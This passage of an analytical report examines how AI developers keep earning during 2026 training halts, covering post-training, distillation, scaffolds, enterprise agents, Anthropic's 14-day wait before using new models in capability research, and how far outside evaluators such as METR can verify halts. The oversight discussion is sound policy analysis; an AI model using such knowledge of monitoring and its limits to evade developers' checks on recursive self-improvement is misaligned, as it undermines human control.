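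How much finished but unreleased models protect a developer's income during a halt depends on how long they would have waited for release anyway. Suppose a developer finishes a model every ten weeks and releases each one ten weeks after finishing it. It then halts training for six weeks, just after finishing one model and releasing the one before it. The finished model still comes out on time, ten weeks after the halt begins. The next model is finished in week 16 instead of week 10. The developer can still release it in week 20 as planned, but only by cutting testing and preparation from ten weeks to four. If it needs all ten weeks, the release slips to week 26, and every later release is also six weeks late unless the developer catches up.

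Unreleased models therefore protect sales only to the extent that they were waiting longer than the tests required. This creates a conflict for a developer that has halted for safety reasons, because the easiest way to hide the delay from customers is to spend less time checking the next model. A model also loses value while it waits. If a rival releases something better, a model that would have led the market in October may be average by December.

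Developers never release some of the models they train. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, during OpenAI's second halt, that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its customers waited only a month or two longer for a new model than OpenAI had planned, even though one model had failed its tests and work on the most capable ones had stopped for six days. The numbering suggests, but doesn't establish, that GPT-6.2 was a corrected version of GPT-6.1. If it was, OpenAI still earned something from much of the shelved model's training.

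Anthropic has been calling for a slower pace, yet it launched models only ten weeks apart. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and their 5.2 successors followed on 9 November. If that interval held, the next release would be due in mid-January, around the earliest date for the delayed pretraining to begin. Anything Anthropic sells then will have to come from models it had pretrained by November. One pretrained model can also provide more than one product. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 use the same underlying model, with different safeguards and different rules about who may use it.

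### The slowdown of summer 2026

None of this helps for long if customers leave as soon as another company has a better model. The nearest thing to a test is Anthropic's third quarter, when its revenue grew by 47%, after growing by 144% in the second quarter. (Early reports gave 45%, based on a preliminary figure of $16.8 billion shown to investors.) Mowshowitz links the slowdown to weaker models, writing that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

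OpenAI's results fit this explanation. In the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue more than doubled, OpenAI's grew by only 18%. In the third, Anthropic's growth slowed and OpenAI's sped up. Such a swing can happen because, according to Sacra, many companies use models from both developers and move work between them as new releases change which is best for a task. A company with accounts at both can switch some of its work in an afternoon.

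But part of the slowdown in percentage growth comes from starting with higher revenue. To grow by 144% again in the third quarter, Anthropic would have needed revenue of $28 billion. In dollars, it added $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, a fall of about a fifth, which is a much smaller slowdown than the percentages suggest.

Lower prices explain some of what remains. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back would raise the increase to $6.0 billion and close about two fifths of the gap. This probably overstates the effect, since some customers used the models more because they were cheaper. The price cuts may also have resulted from weaker models rather than being a separate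 cause. OpenAI was cutting prices aggressively, and a developer has to respond if its models are not clearly better.

Summer holidays are a less convincing explanation. Software developers do take time off in July and August, but OpenAI's growth accelerated in those months. Its customers differ from Anthropic's, though by November most of its revenue also came from businesses. Concerns about how long Anthropic keeps customers' data, which Mowshowitz also mentions, could have limited sales of Fable in particular, even if customers had not lost confidence in its quality.

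Anthropic may also have been short of machines. It rented $5 billion of extra compute at high prices in one quarter, which a company with too few customers would have little reason to do unless it needed the machines for research. If they were for customers, demand was strong and capacity was the problem. The reported compute spending isn't split between customers and research, so it is impossible to tell which use the machines served.

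Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and October's run rate suggests that it did. The recovery followed the release of Fable 5.1 in September, which supports the idea that customers respond to better models. But by then summer had ended and Anthropic had had time to add capacity, either of which could also explain the recovery.

Weaker models probably cost Anthropic some growth but few existing sales. Even in its poor quarter, it added more revenue than OpenAI did, though partly because of how it counts sales through partners. This is encouraging for a developer considering a short halt. However, Anthropic was releasing new models throughout 2026, including some that users disliked. A developer in a long halt would eventually have nothing new to release, and would have to keep its customers with a model that everyone knew was old.

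### How easily customers could leave

Anthropic's contracts would do little to keep customers if that happened. At the end of September, the company had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to Sacra. That is less than it earned in the third quarter alone, and some of it may be due much later. Most customers who pay by the token can send fewer requests. Subscribers take a little longer to leave because they have already paid for the month or year.

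Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much in total, even after accounting for those who left or spent less. But during that year AI agents became much more useful, and Anthropic had some of the best. Many customers could also have left despite the high figure, because a few whose spending grew fiftyfold would outweigh dozens who left.

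Losing a single large customer would noticeably reduce revenue. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 21% of its third-quarter revenue, an average of around $700 million each. Customers can also leave for reasons unrelated to model quality. Sacra, citing Forbes, reports that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

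A safety-minded developer may choose to turn away some revenue. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion. It could lose some of that income if it used a halt to enforce its rules more strictly. As with OpenAI's extra monitoring, though, the loss would not strictly be a cost of halting.

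### Data that would show how long a model earns

The loss of income depends heavily on how fast customers leave. Suppose Anthropic is earning $6.75 billion a month when a rival releases a clearly better model, and Anthropic can't match it for three months. Compared with steady sales, Anthropic loses about $2 billion over the period if customers move 5% of their remaining spending elsewhere each month, and about $7 billion if they move 20%. Both rates are invented, and nothing in the company's published accounts rules out either one.

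The most useful evidence would be each model's monthly revenue from release to withdrawal, marked with the release dates of competing models. It would show whether an old model's sales fall gradually or collapse, and whether its customers move to the same developer's next model or to a rival. A developer loses little when customers move from Opus 5 to its own Opus 5.5, but its total revenue would look much the same if they left for OpenAI and new customers replaced them.

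Revenue alone would not show whether a change came from prices or from use. Strauss and O'Reilly want AI companies to report how many tokens they process for customers, with the revenue and cost per token, much as oil companies have to report their output, prices and production costs. If a model's revenue fell because its price had dropped while use kept rising, the developer would know that customers still wanted it. Costs per token would also show whether the developer could afford to keep cutting the price through a long halt.

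OpenRouter, a service through which developers can reach many companies' models, already publishes a ranking of those models by tokens processed. In the week ending 18 August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was third and Claude Opus 5 was ninth, which is consistent with Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic's summer. But OpenRouter cautions that tokens don't translate directly into users or spending. Its customers also probably leave an ageing model faster than a bank or hospital that has spent months connecting one to its own systems, because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy.

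Researchers could learn more by comparing how large customers who buy from several developers divided their spending before and after each launch. A breakdown by type of task would also show whether difficult work moves to new models sooner than routine work. Anthropic's delay could eventually provide a useful case. If its next major model launches in 2027 at least six weeks late, and the company reveals both the original and actual launch dates, researchers will be able to measure how well its older models kept customers between those dates.

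## Improving a model without a new pretraining run

A developer with no newly pretrained model to release can still make its existing models better or cheaper to run. It can train them further, use them to train smaller models, let them do more computation for each answer, or improve the software around them. All four methods start from a pretrained network, so they remain available in a halt that stops only pretraining. Frontier developers already use these methods constantly, so only the extra improvement from freed chips and staff offsets the losses from the halt.

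### Further post-training

Fine-tuning on examples is the simplest kind of post-training. Staff collect requests paired with good answers, such as legal questions with memos by experienced lawyers, and train the model to predict the answers, much as it learned to predict text in pretraining. The training is quick and cheap because it uses far less data than pretraining. It works well for teaching formats, tone and the conventions of a profession. But somebody has to write or find every example, which becomes expensive when one good answer takes an expert a week.

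Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on solutions it finds itself, which software can check for some tasks. To train a model to fix bugs, engineers give it a faulty program and a set of tests. If the model makes 64 attempts and ten pass, the software reinforces the steps in those ten. Maths problems with known answers work the same way. No quick test shows whether a marketing plan is good, so the developer has to rely on people or other models to grade it.

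RL also needs some successes to reinforce. If a model solves a task in 5% of its attempts, a batch of 64 will contain at least one success 96% of the time. If it solves the task once in a thousand attempts, only about 6% of batches will contain a success, and the model learns almost nothing from the others. It also learns little from a task that it always solves. Engineers therefore have to keep finding tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always, and a better pretrained model would solve more of the difficult ones often enough to learn from them. This is a reason to expect diminishing returns from RL during a long halt in pretraining.

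### Distillation into cheaper models

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The developer gathers a broad set of requests, runs the teacher on them, discards the answers that fail a check, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The student usually remains weaker than the teacher, but it improves a lot and still costs little to run. Distillation can improve a developer's cheaper products during a halt, but it won't replace the delayed frontier model.

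Improving a cheaper model doesn't always raise profits. In the earlier example, an engineer paid $10 for a bug fix with Opus 5.5 and $25 with Fable 5.1. Suppose the chips for the job cost the developer $2 with Opus and $8 with Fable, so it keeps $8 with Opus and $17 with Fable. If distillation makes Opus good enough that the engineer switches to it, the developer earns less unless the engineer runs more than twice as many jobs.

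The result changes if the developer has more customers than its chips can serve. Each dollar of chip time then earns $4 with Opus and about $2 with Fable, so moving customers to Opus, the cheaper model, frees chips for people the developer had been turning away. Distillation also pays if the engineer would otherwise have left for a rival's cheaper model.

### More computation for each answer

A developer can also improve answers without changing the model's weights. The usual way is to have the model generate more reasoning before it answers, so it can break a problem into steps, find mistakes and try another approach. Generating the extra reasoning tokens takes chip time, which makes the answer slower and more expensive.

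Another way is to run the model several times on the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model answers correctly on 30% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one right answer in five attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Ten attempts raise it to 97%. The second five attempts therefore add 14 percentage points, compared with the 53 gained by going from one attempt to five.

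Those gains require a way to identify the right answer. For a bug fix, software can run the tests after each attempt and stop at the first success, which takes an average of 2.8 attempts with a limit of five. A customer who gets five marketing plans and can't tell which is best has to choose one at random, so the chance of success returns to 30%.

Most checks fall between those cases. A checker might accept every right answer but also one wrong answer in five. If the developer uses the first answer it accepts, five attempts give a 64% chance of success instead of 83%. More attempts can't raise that chance above 68%, because the checker still accepts some wrong answers. Taking the most common answer can work without a checker, but it fails when the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

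The formula also assumes that the model is equally likely to solve every task. If a model that averages 30% always solves 30% of its tasks and never solves the rest, repeated attempts add nothing. Real tasks vary less sharply, but any variation in difficulty lowers the result below 83% unless the developer deliberately makes each attempt different from the last.

### Better scaffolds

A scaffold is software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools and memory and running it in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model writes a command. The scaffold then runs the command and returns the result so the model can write the next one. Engineers can improve a scaffold by adding a better search tool, having it keep notes when the record of the work grows too long, or having another copy of the model review each change.

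Small improvements in per-step accuracy compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time. If a second copy of the model reviews each step and catches half the mistakes, the agent gets 97.5% of steps right and completes the whole task 60% of the time. The developer pays for the reviewer's tokens but doesn't have to train anything.

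Scaffold work needs engineers more than large clusters, so staff from a halted training run could begin it quickly. How much they can add depends on how good the model already is. A later model may plan and check its own work without help, which would make some of the old scaffold unnecessary.

### How much pretraining these methods can replace

These methods improve different things, so they are hard to compare with each other or with a larger training run. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used a single measure for all of them, compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase pretraining compute to get the same improvement.

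To calculate an improvement's compute-equivalent gain, researchers start with a model trained as efficiently as possible using an amount of compute C. They apply the improvement and measure the model's new score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. They then estimate C′, the training compute an unimproved model would need to reach that score. The gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the score on that benchmark as much as five times the pretraining compute would have.

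Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from other researchers' papers. They often had only enough data to set a lower limit on a gain. For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on benchmarks for maths and factual knowledge. GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much compute, so the gain from the tools was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The table gives some of their other estimates.

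| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples and human preferences (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | 0.31% | Unchanged |
| Distillation from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
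| 100 attempts, with a trained checker choosing one | More than 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| A scaffold that plans, remembers and learns from mistakes (LATS) | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |

Most of the methods in the survey improved benchmark performance by as much as using more than five times the training compute would. The one-time compute needed to apply them was typically less than 1% of the amount used in pretraining. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. At that price, $500,000 of fine-tuning could improve a benchmark score as much as a $250 million training run, if the cost of training rises in proportion to compute.

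But these gains are usually narrower than those from more pretraining, which tends to help with almost everything. Teaching a model to use a calculator, for example, doesn't improve its legal writing. Methods that add no training cost can also be expensive to use. If a method multiplies the cost of an answer by 200, an answer that used to cost 10 cents in chip time costs $20. A customer might pay that for a mathematical proof but not for a routine email.

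These estimates are also old, and developers already have much of the benefit. The survey compared improved models with fairly plain ones from the early 2020s. Models on sale in 2026 already follow instructions, reason at length and use tools, so further gains during a halt would have to come from new methods or better versions of the old ones. Davidson and colleagues expected researchers to keep finding such improvements, but they didn't know how much the methods could add when combined. Two methods with a gain of 5 each won't necessarily give a gain of 25, because both may fix the same mistakes.

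### Evidence from 2026

The clearest way to measure what a developer could gain during a halt would be to test one pretrained model on the same tasks with different amounts of RL, reasoning and scaffolding. Outsiders can try different scaffolds and repeated attempts on any model they can use, but only the developer can do more RL on a model whose weights it keeps secret.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is more recent but less direct evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

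This suggests that better methods can speed up progress a good deal without a matching increase in compute. It doesn't show that a developer can keep the same pace with a fixed pretrained model. Some better methods make pretraining more efficient, and those can't improve a product until the developer pretrains a new model. Anthropic's training compute was also still growing, though its growth hadn't sped up enough to explain the results.

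The estimate is uncertain too. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which suit RL best. A company could improve quickly on these tasks and more slowly on work that is harder to grade.

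Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic could use every part of the training process, including pretraining, during the period METR studied. In a long halt, the returns to post-training alone could start to fall even if the returns to the whole process had not.

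Diminishing returns would also limit the offset in a short halt. Suppose each doubling of RL compute adds three points to a benchmark score, and idle chips let a developer do 50% more RL than it had planned. The extra RL would add only about 1.8 points to what the planned RL would have achieved.

Anthropic has more detailed evidence. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what its researchers saw, which included separate data on pretraining and RL, the compute used for each, and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. The company's reason was that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is plausible, since a rival would benefit from knowing which kinds of training still give large returns.

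Release dates are weaker evidence. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1. If pretraining still takes months, as Amodei said in 2024, Fable 5.2 may have come from more post-training on the same pretrained network. But training runs can overlap, so it could also have come from a separate pretraining run that began much earlier.

### What each halt allowed

Anthropic's delay left all four methods available. OpenAI's halts were shorter but stopped some of the most valuable work. The entries for distillation and scaffolds in this table are inferred from the scope each company announced.

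| Method | OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further post-training | No RL for two weeks on the latest models meant for release; largest RL run on hold; smaller runs continued | No tool-using training on the most capable models | Allowed |
| Distillation | Allowed, with limits on work involving Astra or cybersecurity | Allowed where the most capable models didn't need tools | Allowed |
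| More computation for each answer | Allowed for customers | Allowed for customers; no internal tool use by the most capable models | Allowed |
| Better scaffolds | Allowed, but with delays until tool-using workloads returned | Stopped for the most capable models; possible for others | Allowed |

The stop on tool use in September particularly hindered work on agents. Models learn to use tools in RL by using them, and engineers can't properly test a scaffold without running a model in it. OpenAI could still have improved how its most capable models wrote or answered questions, but not how they carried out long tasks on a computer. Such tasks use many tokens, so they are probably among the most profitable things to improve.

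The summer halt left more room, because other research and work on customer products continued, as Fortune reported in August. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said new models were still due soon and the pause would affect later releases. Developers overlap work on successive models, and those closest to release had presumably finished most of their RL, so customers wouldn't notice the lost weeks until the following models arrived late.

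Anthropic was allowed to keep improving its models but had fewer people to do it, because some of the staff it had moved to safety and security work could otherwise have written RL tasks or improved scaffolds. It was also holding back new models from general release and had postponed the full internal use of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). These restrictions could delay the income from post-training even though that training continued.

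### Whether better models defeat the purpose of a halt

A model's abilities can be dangerous whichever stage of training they come from. If six weeks of RL make an existing model as good at hacking as a newly pretrained one would have been, the risk is still there even though the developer skipped the pretraining run. Davidson and colleagues recognized this problem in 2023 and suggested a "safety buffer", where developers turn on protections before a model's abilities reach a dangerous level, to leave room for later improvements.

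The risk depends partly on the type of improvement. A scaffold that helps an agent search a hospital's records adds little to its ability to attack computer networks. RL on difficult programming tasks may add a lot, since the same skills help a model find and exploit flaws in software. Distillation can make a dangerous skill cheaper and available to more people, though it doesn't raise the highest level of ability. A developer that wanted to keep most of the income with less of the risk could favour narrow products and skip general coding training.

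Whether further post-training is compatible with a halt also depends on what the halt is for. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic postponed pretraining mainly to improve the security of the next model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Better post-training of existing models is compatible with that aim if Anthropic's current protections can handle the improved models. If a model outgrows those protections before January, the company will face the problem that it delayed pretraining to avoid.

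OpenAI's summer halt was better suited to this risk, because it directly stopped RL on the latest models. OpenAI said that developing and testing models inside the company becomes more dangerous as the models become more capable. That danger exists even without a product launch or a new pretraining run.

If the aim is to slow AI progress as a whole, continued research is an even larger gap. Researchers test new training methods on small models and use the best ones in the next large run. Suppose their discoveries double the efficiency of pretraining each year. Six more weeks of research would then let Anthropic get about 8% more out of the same chips when it starts in January. The model would still be late, but it would be better than the one Anthropic could have trained in November.

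AI already does much of this research. OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Neither number measures progress directly, since agents can run unhelpful experiments and more code isn't always better. But given how much these companies already use AI, pausing only pretraining is unlikely to stop models from contributing to their successors.

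Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risks from more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Anthropic reaches it when model abilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might reach the threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that it already had. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

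### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also announced in November that, after training each model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The company intends this as a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human help or understanding.

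The company's researchers can still use the previous model during those two weeks, so they lose only the extra help the new one would give them. If Anthropic finishes a frontier model every ten weeks, its newest one will be unavailable for this research 20% of the time. Customers don't lose anything directly, because the rule doesn't stop the company from selling the model. Some of the wait will probably overlap with pre-release testing.

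Amodei's proposed legislation is much stricter. It would impose an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. If a new model were ready every ten weeks, a 60-day wait would keep the newest one out of capability research 86% of the time. A 90-day wait would always keep it out, because its successor would be ready 20 days before the wait ended. The Straits Times described the choice of 14 days as a sign of the pressure on Anthropic to balance safety with investors' demands for new models. A company that adopted the longer wait alone would also risk falling behind rivals whose researchers could use their best models immediately.

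The AI Futures Project has estimated how much these waits would delay the milestones it forecasts. Lifland writes that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The second delay is longer because each model arrives late and so starts helping with the next one late.

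By these estimates, a lasting 14-day wait slows dangerous capabilities more than the six-week delay to pretraining, which the same group estimates slows them by two to three days. But the comparison assumes that Anthropic keeps the wait for years if necessary, and the company has committed only to an experiment. For the longer waits, Lifland also generously assumed that the rule would cover every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's rule covers models that advance the frontier, so a series of smaller updates might avoid it.

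Capabilities research is also hard to separate from other work. In a new model's first two weeks, a team might use it to make inference cheaper. If the same code later makes RL attempts cheaper too, work done to serve customers has also helped build a more capable model. Such work offsets some of what the developer loses during the halt, but it also means the halt slows progress less than its length suggests.

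### A delay or a normal gap

All of this assumes that Anthropic really postponed something. Replying to StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called Archimedes asked whether the company might have just finished a round of pretraining and planned to spend the next six weeks on post-training anyway. If so, it would be presenting a normal part of its schedule as a safety measure. 刘 found that people online were similarly suspicious of OpenAI's August pause and wondered whether safety might become an excuse for training runs that had gone badly.

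But Amodei's statement gave the original month and the reason for the change. Another commenter, Jacob Young, argued that if such a public claim were false, an employee would probably expose it. Anthropic's shares had also begun trading that month, so misleading investors about its plans could bring lawsuits. These are good reasons to think the company changed its schedule.

Anthropic's other actions are less useful evidence of whether it would have started pretraining without the halt. It moved staff to safety work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. This shows that it used the time for safety, but it could have done the same work during a gap in its normal schedule.

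The safety decision could also account for only part of the delay. Suppose Anthropic planned to begin training on 23 November and now begins on 4 January, six weeks later. If its new data centre wasn't going to be ready until 14 December, the safety decision caused only three weeks of delay. The loss from the halt would be smaller than it seemed, but so would the gains from using the chips for other work, because they weren't available before 14 December.

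### What outside evaluators could check

Evaluators embedded at Anthropic could resolve much of this. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It said it can't publish some information, such as details of compute and training, and wants evaluators to examine that information and share their conclusions.

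With this access, METR could compare the planned start of pretraining with the actual one, and read the internal messages that explain the change. It could check cluster records to see whether the chips were used during those weeks for RL, smaller experiments or customers' requests. It could also measure how much Anthropic's best internal model improved during the delay by testing it at the beginning and end. For the 14-day wait, it would need logs of which teams used a new model and for what.

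Interpreting the improvement would be much harder than verifying the start date and the logs. Most of the effect of a pretraining delay appears months later, so test scores might keep rising at their usual rate until January even if the delay worked. METR would have to compare later models with a forecast of what Anthropic would have built without the delay, and reasonable people could disagree about that forecast.

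Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can be an effective check. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. Some METR employees also have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its report on how quickly Anthropic was accelerating. That report suggests the evaluators can reach conclusions that increase public pressure on the company, but its redactions show how much control Anthropic keeps over the supporting evidence.

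Information about the delay may be easier to release than METR's research data. Anthropic could let METR publish the original start date and whether most of the idle chips were used to serve customers or to improve models. Neither would reveal how Anthropic's training works. METR could also report a breach of the 14-day wait, though it would have no power to stop one.

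## Products, agents and enterprise integrations

A developer can also earn more from its existing models by building products around them and connecting them to the systems where customers keep their work. None of this requires training, so it can continue during any halt that still allows engineers to run the models.

### Why a connected model earns more

A hypothetical insurer of commercial buildings employs 100 underwriters, who decide which buildings to insure and at what price. They use a model through a chat window. Each underwriter asks ten questions a day, and for each question pastes in 2,000 tokens of text and gets 500 back. At the list prices for Opus 5.5, the insurer pays $18 a day.

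The model has no access to the insurer's building surveys, past claims or pricing rules, so its advice stays general unless somebody finds the right documents and pastes them in. Once engineers connect it to those records, an agent prepares every application as it arrives. For each one, it reads 300,000 tokens of documents and writes 10,000 tokens of notes, calculations and a draft decision. The insurer pays $1.40 per application, so 500 applications a day bring the developer $700, about 39 times what it earned from the chat window with the same model at the same prices.

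Because the agent is connected to the insurer's data, its work is specific enough to use. It has permission to take some actions, such as requesting a missing survey, while a person makes the final decision. It also starts whenever an application arrives, so employees don't have to remember to use it. The insurer's bill is larger, but if an underwriter's time costs $60 an hour and the agent saves half an hour per application, the insurer saves $30 for each $1.40 it spends.

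Sacra describes tools that Anthropic sells for this kind of work. Connectors give Claude access to other programs, and Skills are reusable instructions and scripts for particular jobs. Claude Managed Agents provides the software and machines that run an agent, for $0.08 per hour of activity on top of the usual token charges. An agent that worked nonstop for 30 days would add about $58 in hourly fees, so most of the income from such agents presumably comes from tokens.

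A model connected to business software doesn't always have to be the best one. In *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks*, Gjorgjievski (2026) connected Fable 5 and a weaker open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to 17 business programs, including Gmail, Salesforce and Slack, and gave each model 47 tasks. Fable 5 completed all of them and GLM-5.2 completed 45. The test comes from Composio, which sells such connections and benefits if they seem to matter more than the model. At GLM-5.2's failure rate, the insurer would also have about 21 failed tasks a day. Still, the result suggests that an older model can remain useful for routine work once engineers have connected it. Rivals selling cheap models would have the same advantage as a halted developer.

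### From pilot to daily use

The next table follows the insurer's project from the first meeting to daily use. The durations are invented.

| Step | Weeks | Would more engineers help? | Would a better model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers choose the task and measure how long it takes now | 2 | No | No |
| Lawyers and security staff approve access to customers' records | 6 | A little | No |
| Engineers connect the databases, documents and email | 4 | Yes | Somewhat |
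| Engineers and senior underwriters test the agent on 200 past applications | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Ten underwriters use it and check everything it does | 6 | No | Yes |
| The insurer trains its other staff and extends the agent to every application | 4 | A little | Somewhat |

The approval step is slow because the agent needs access to confidential records and could send them to the wrong person. The insurer has to decide which records the agent may read, which actions need a person's consent and who is responsible for mistakes. The developer's engineers can answer questions and set up activity logs, but they can't make these decisions.

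Testing shows which problems engineers can solve. If the agent missed a fire hazard because the survey never reached it, an engineer can repair the connection. If the agent had the survey but misunderstood it, clearer instructions may help, but the insurer may need a better model. In the pilot, an agent that makes a serious mistake in one application out of ten saves little time, because an underwriter has to check all of its work. If it makes one in a thousand applications, the underwriters can concentrate on the most expensive buildings.

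A better model can also replace some of the engineering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of how well models operate ordinary computer software, at about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task. If an agent can reliably click through the insurer's old claims program, engineers don't have to write a custom connection to it. Some of the integration work a developer does during a halt could therefore lose its value when the next model arrives.

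Much of this work happens outside the AI companies. Sacra reports that the accounting and consulting firm PwC is building Claude into its work for clients, and that it cut one underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. PwC may have changed other parts of the process too, so the model may not account for all of the time saved. Anthropic has committed an initial $100 million to training and supporting partners like PwC. The more integration work these partners do, the less a developer's own engineers can add when a training halt frees them to help.

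### How much use remains unsold

By most measures, businesses could use far more AI than they do. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

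These figures leave a lot of room for growth, but they don't show how much of it would become sales for developers. A restaurant may never need as much AI as a publisher. The surveys also measure how many companies use AI, not how much they use, so a company that moves from occasional questions to agents could spend many times more without changing either percentage.

The evidence on profits is less encouraging. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before, although AI companies' sales had grown greatly. Most companies may not yet have connected the models to their main work, in which case more engineers would help. Or the models may still make too many mistakes, in which case companies need better models. The survey result fits both explanations, so it doesn't show whether a developer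 that had halted training would find new sales.

Some companies also want to spend less on AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that a company had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, according to a consultant who advised its finance chief. Agents make such accidents easier because they can keep working and spending when nobody is watching. A developer that helps customers control their bills may lose some revenue at first, but those customers are more likely to let agents do more work later.

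### Large customers and agent products

Spending can rise quickly among companies that adopt AI. According to Tully, Anthropic had 950 customers paying more than $100,000 a year in September 2025 and 11,900 in September 2026. Rijo reports that more than 1,900 of the 11,900 paid over $1 million and about 250 paid over $10 million. By Sacra's figures, the 11,900 provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months, an average of $2.2 million each. Anthropic's roughly 40 million other customers paid an average of about $230.

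The number of large customers had also risen fast the year before. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) said that the number of its accounts worth more than $100,000 had grown nearly sevenfold in a year, although it counted them by run rate. Many of the new large customers were probably small ones that expanded. Anthropic's existing customers increased their spending about ninefold over the latest year, and at that rate a customer that had spent a little over $11,000 would have passed $100,000. Such customers can keep increasing their spending during a halt without much help from the developer, because a company that has connected one department already knows how to connect the next.

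Much of this spending goes to agents. Claude Code, which Anthropic fully launched in May 2025, reads a company's program, edits the files and runs the tests. Its annualized revenue passed $2.5 billion in less than a year, according to the news site SiliconANGLE. Claude Cowork does similar multi-step work with documents, spreadsheets and other office files. Anthropic began merging it with Claude chat in September 2026. Parekh credits the two products with driving Anthropic's growth, but Anthropic hasn't published Cowork's revenue separately.

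Other professions may not adopt agents as eagerly as programmers have. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) points out that when software becomes cheaper to produce, companies may write more of it. An insurer that processes claims faster doesn't get more claims, so its spending on AI may level off once an agent handles all of them. Programmers can also install Claude Code themselves, and their tests catch many of its mistakes. Cowork has to succeed in offices where connecting the software is harder and nobody has written tests.

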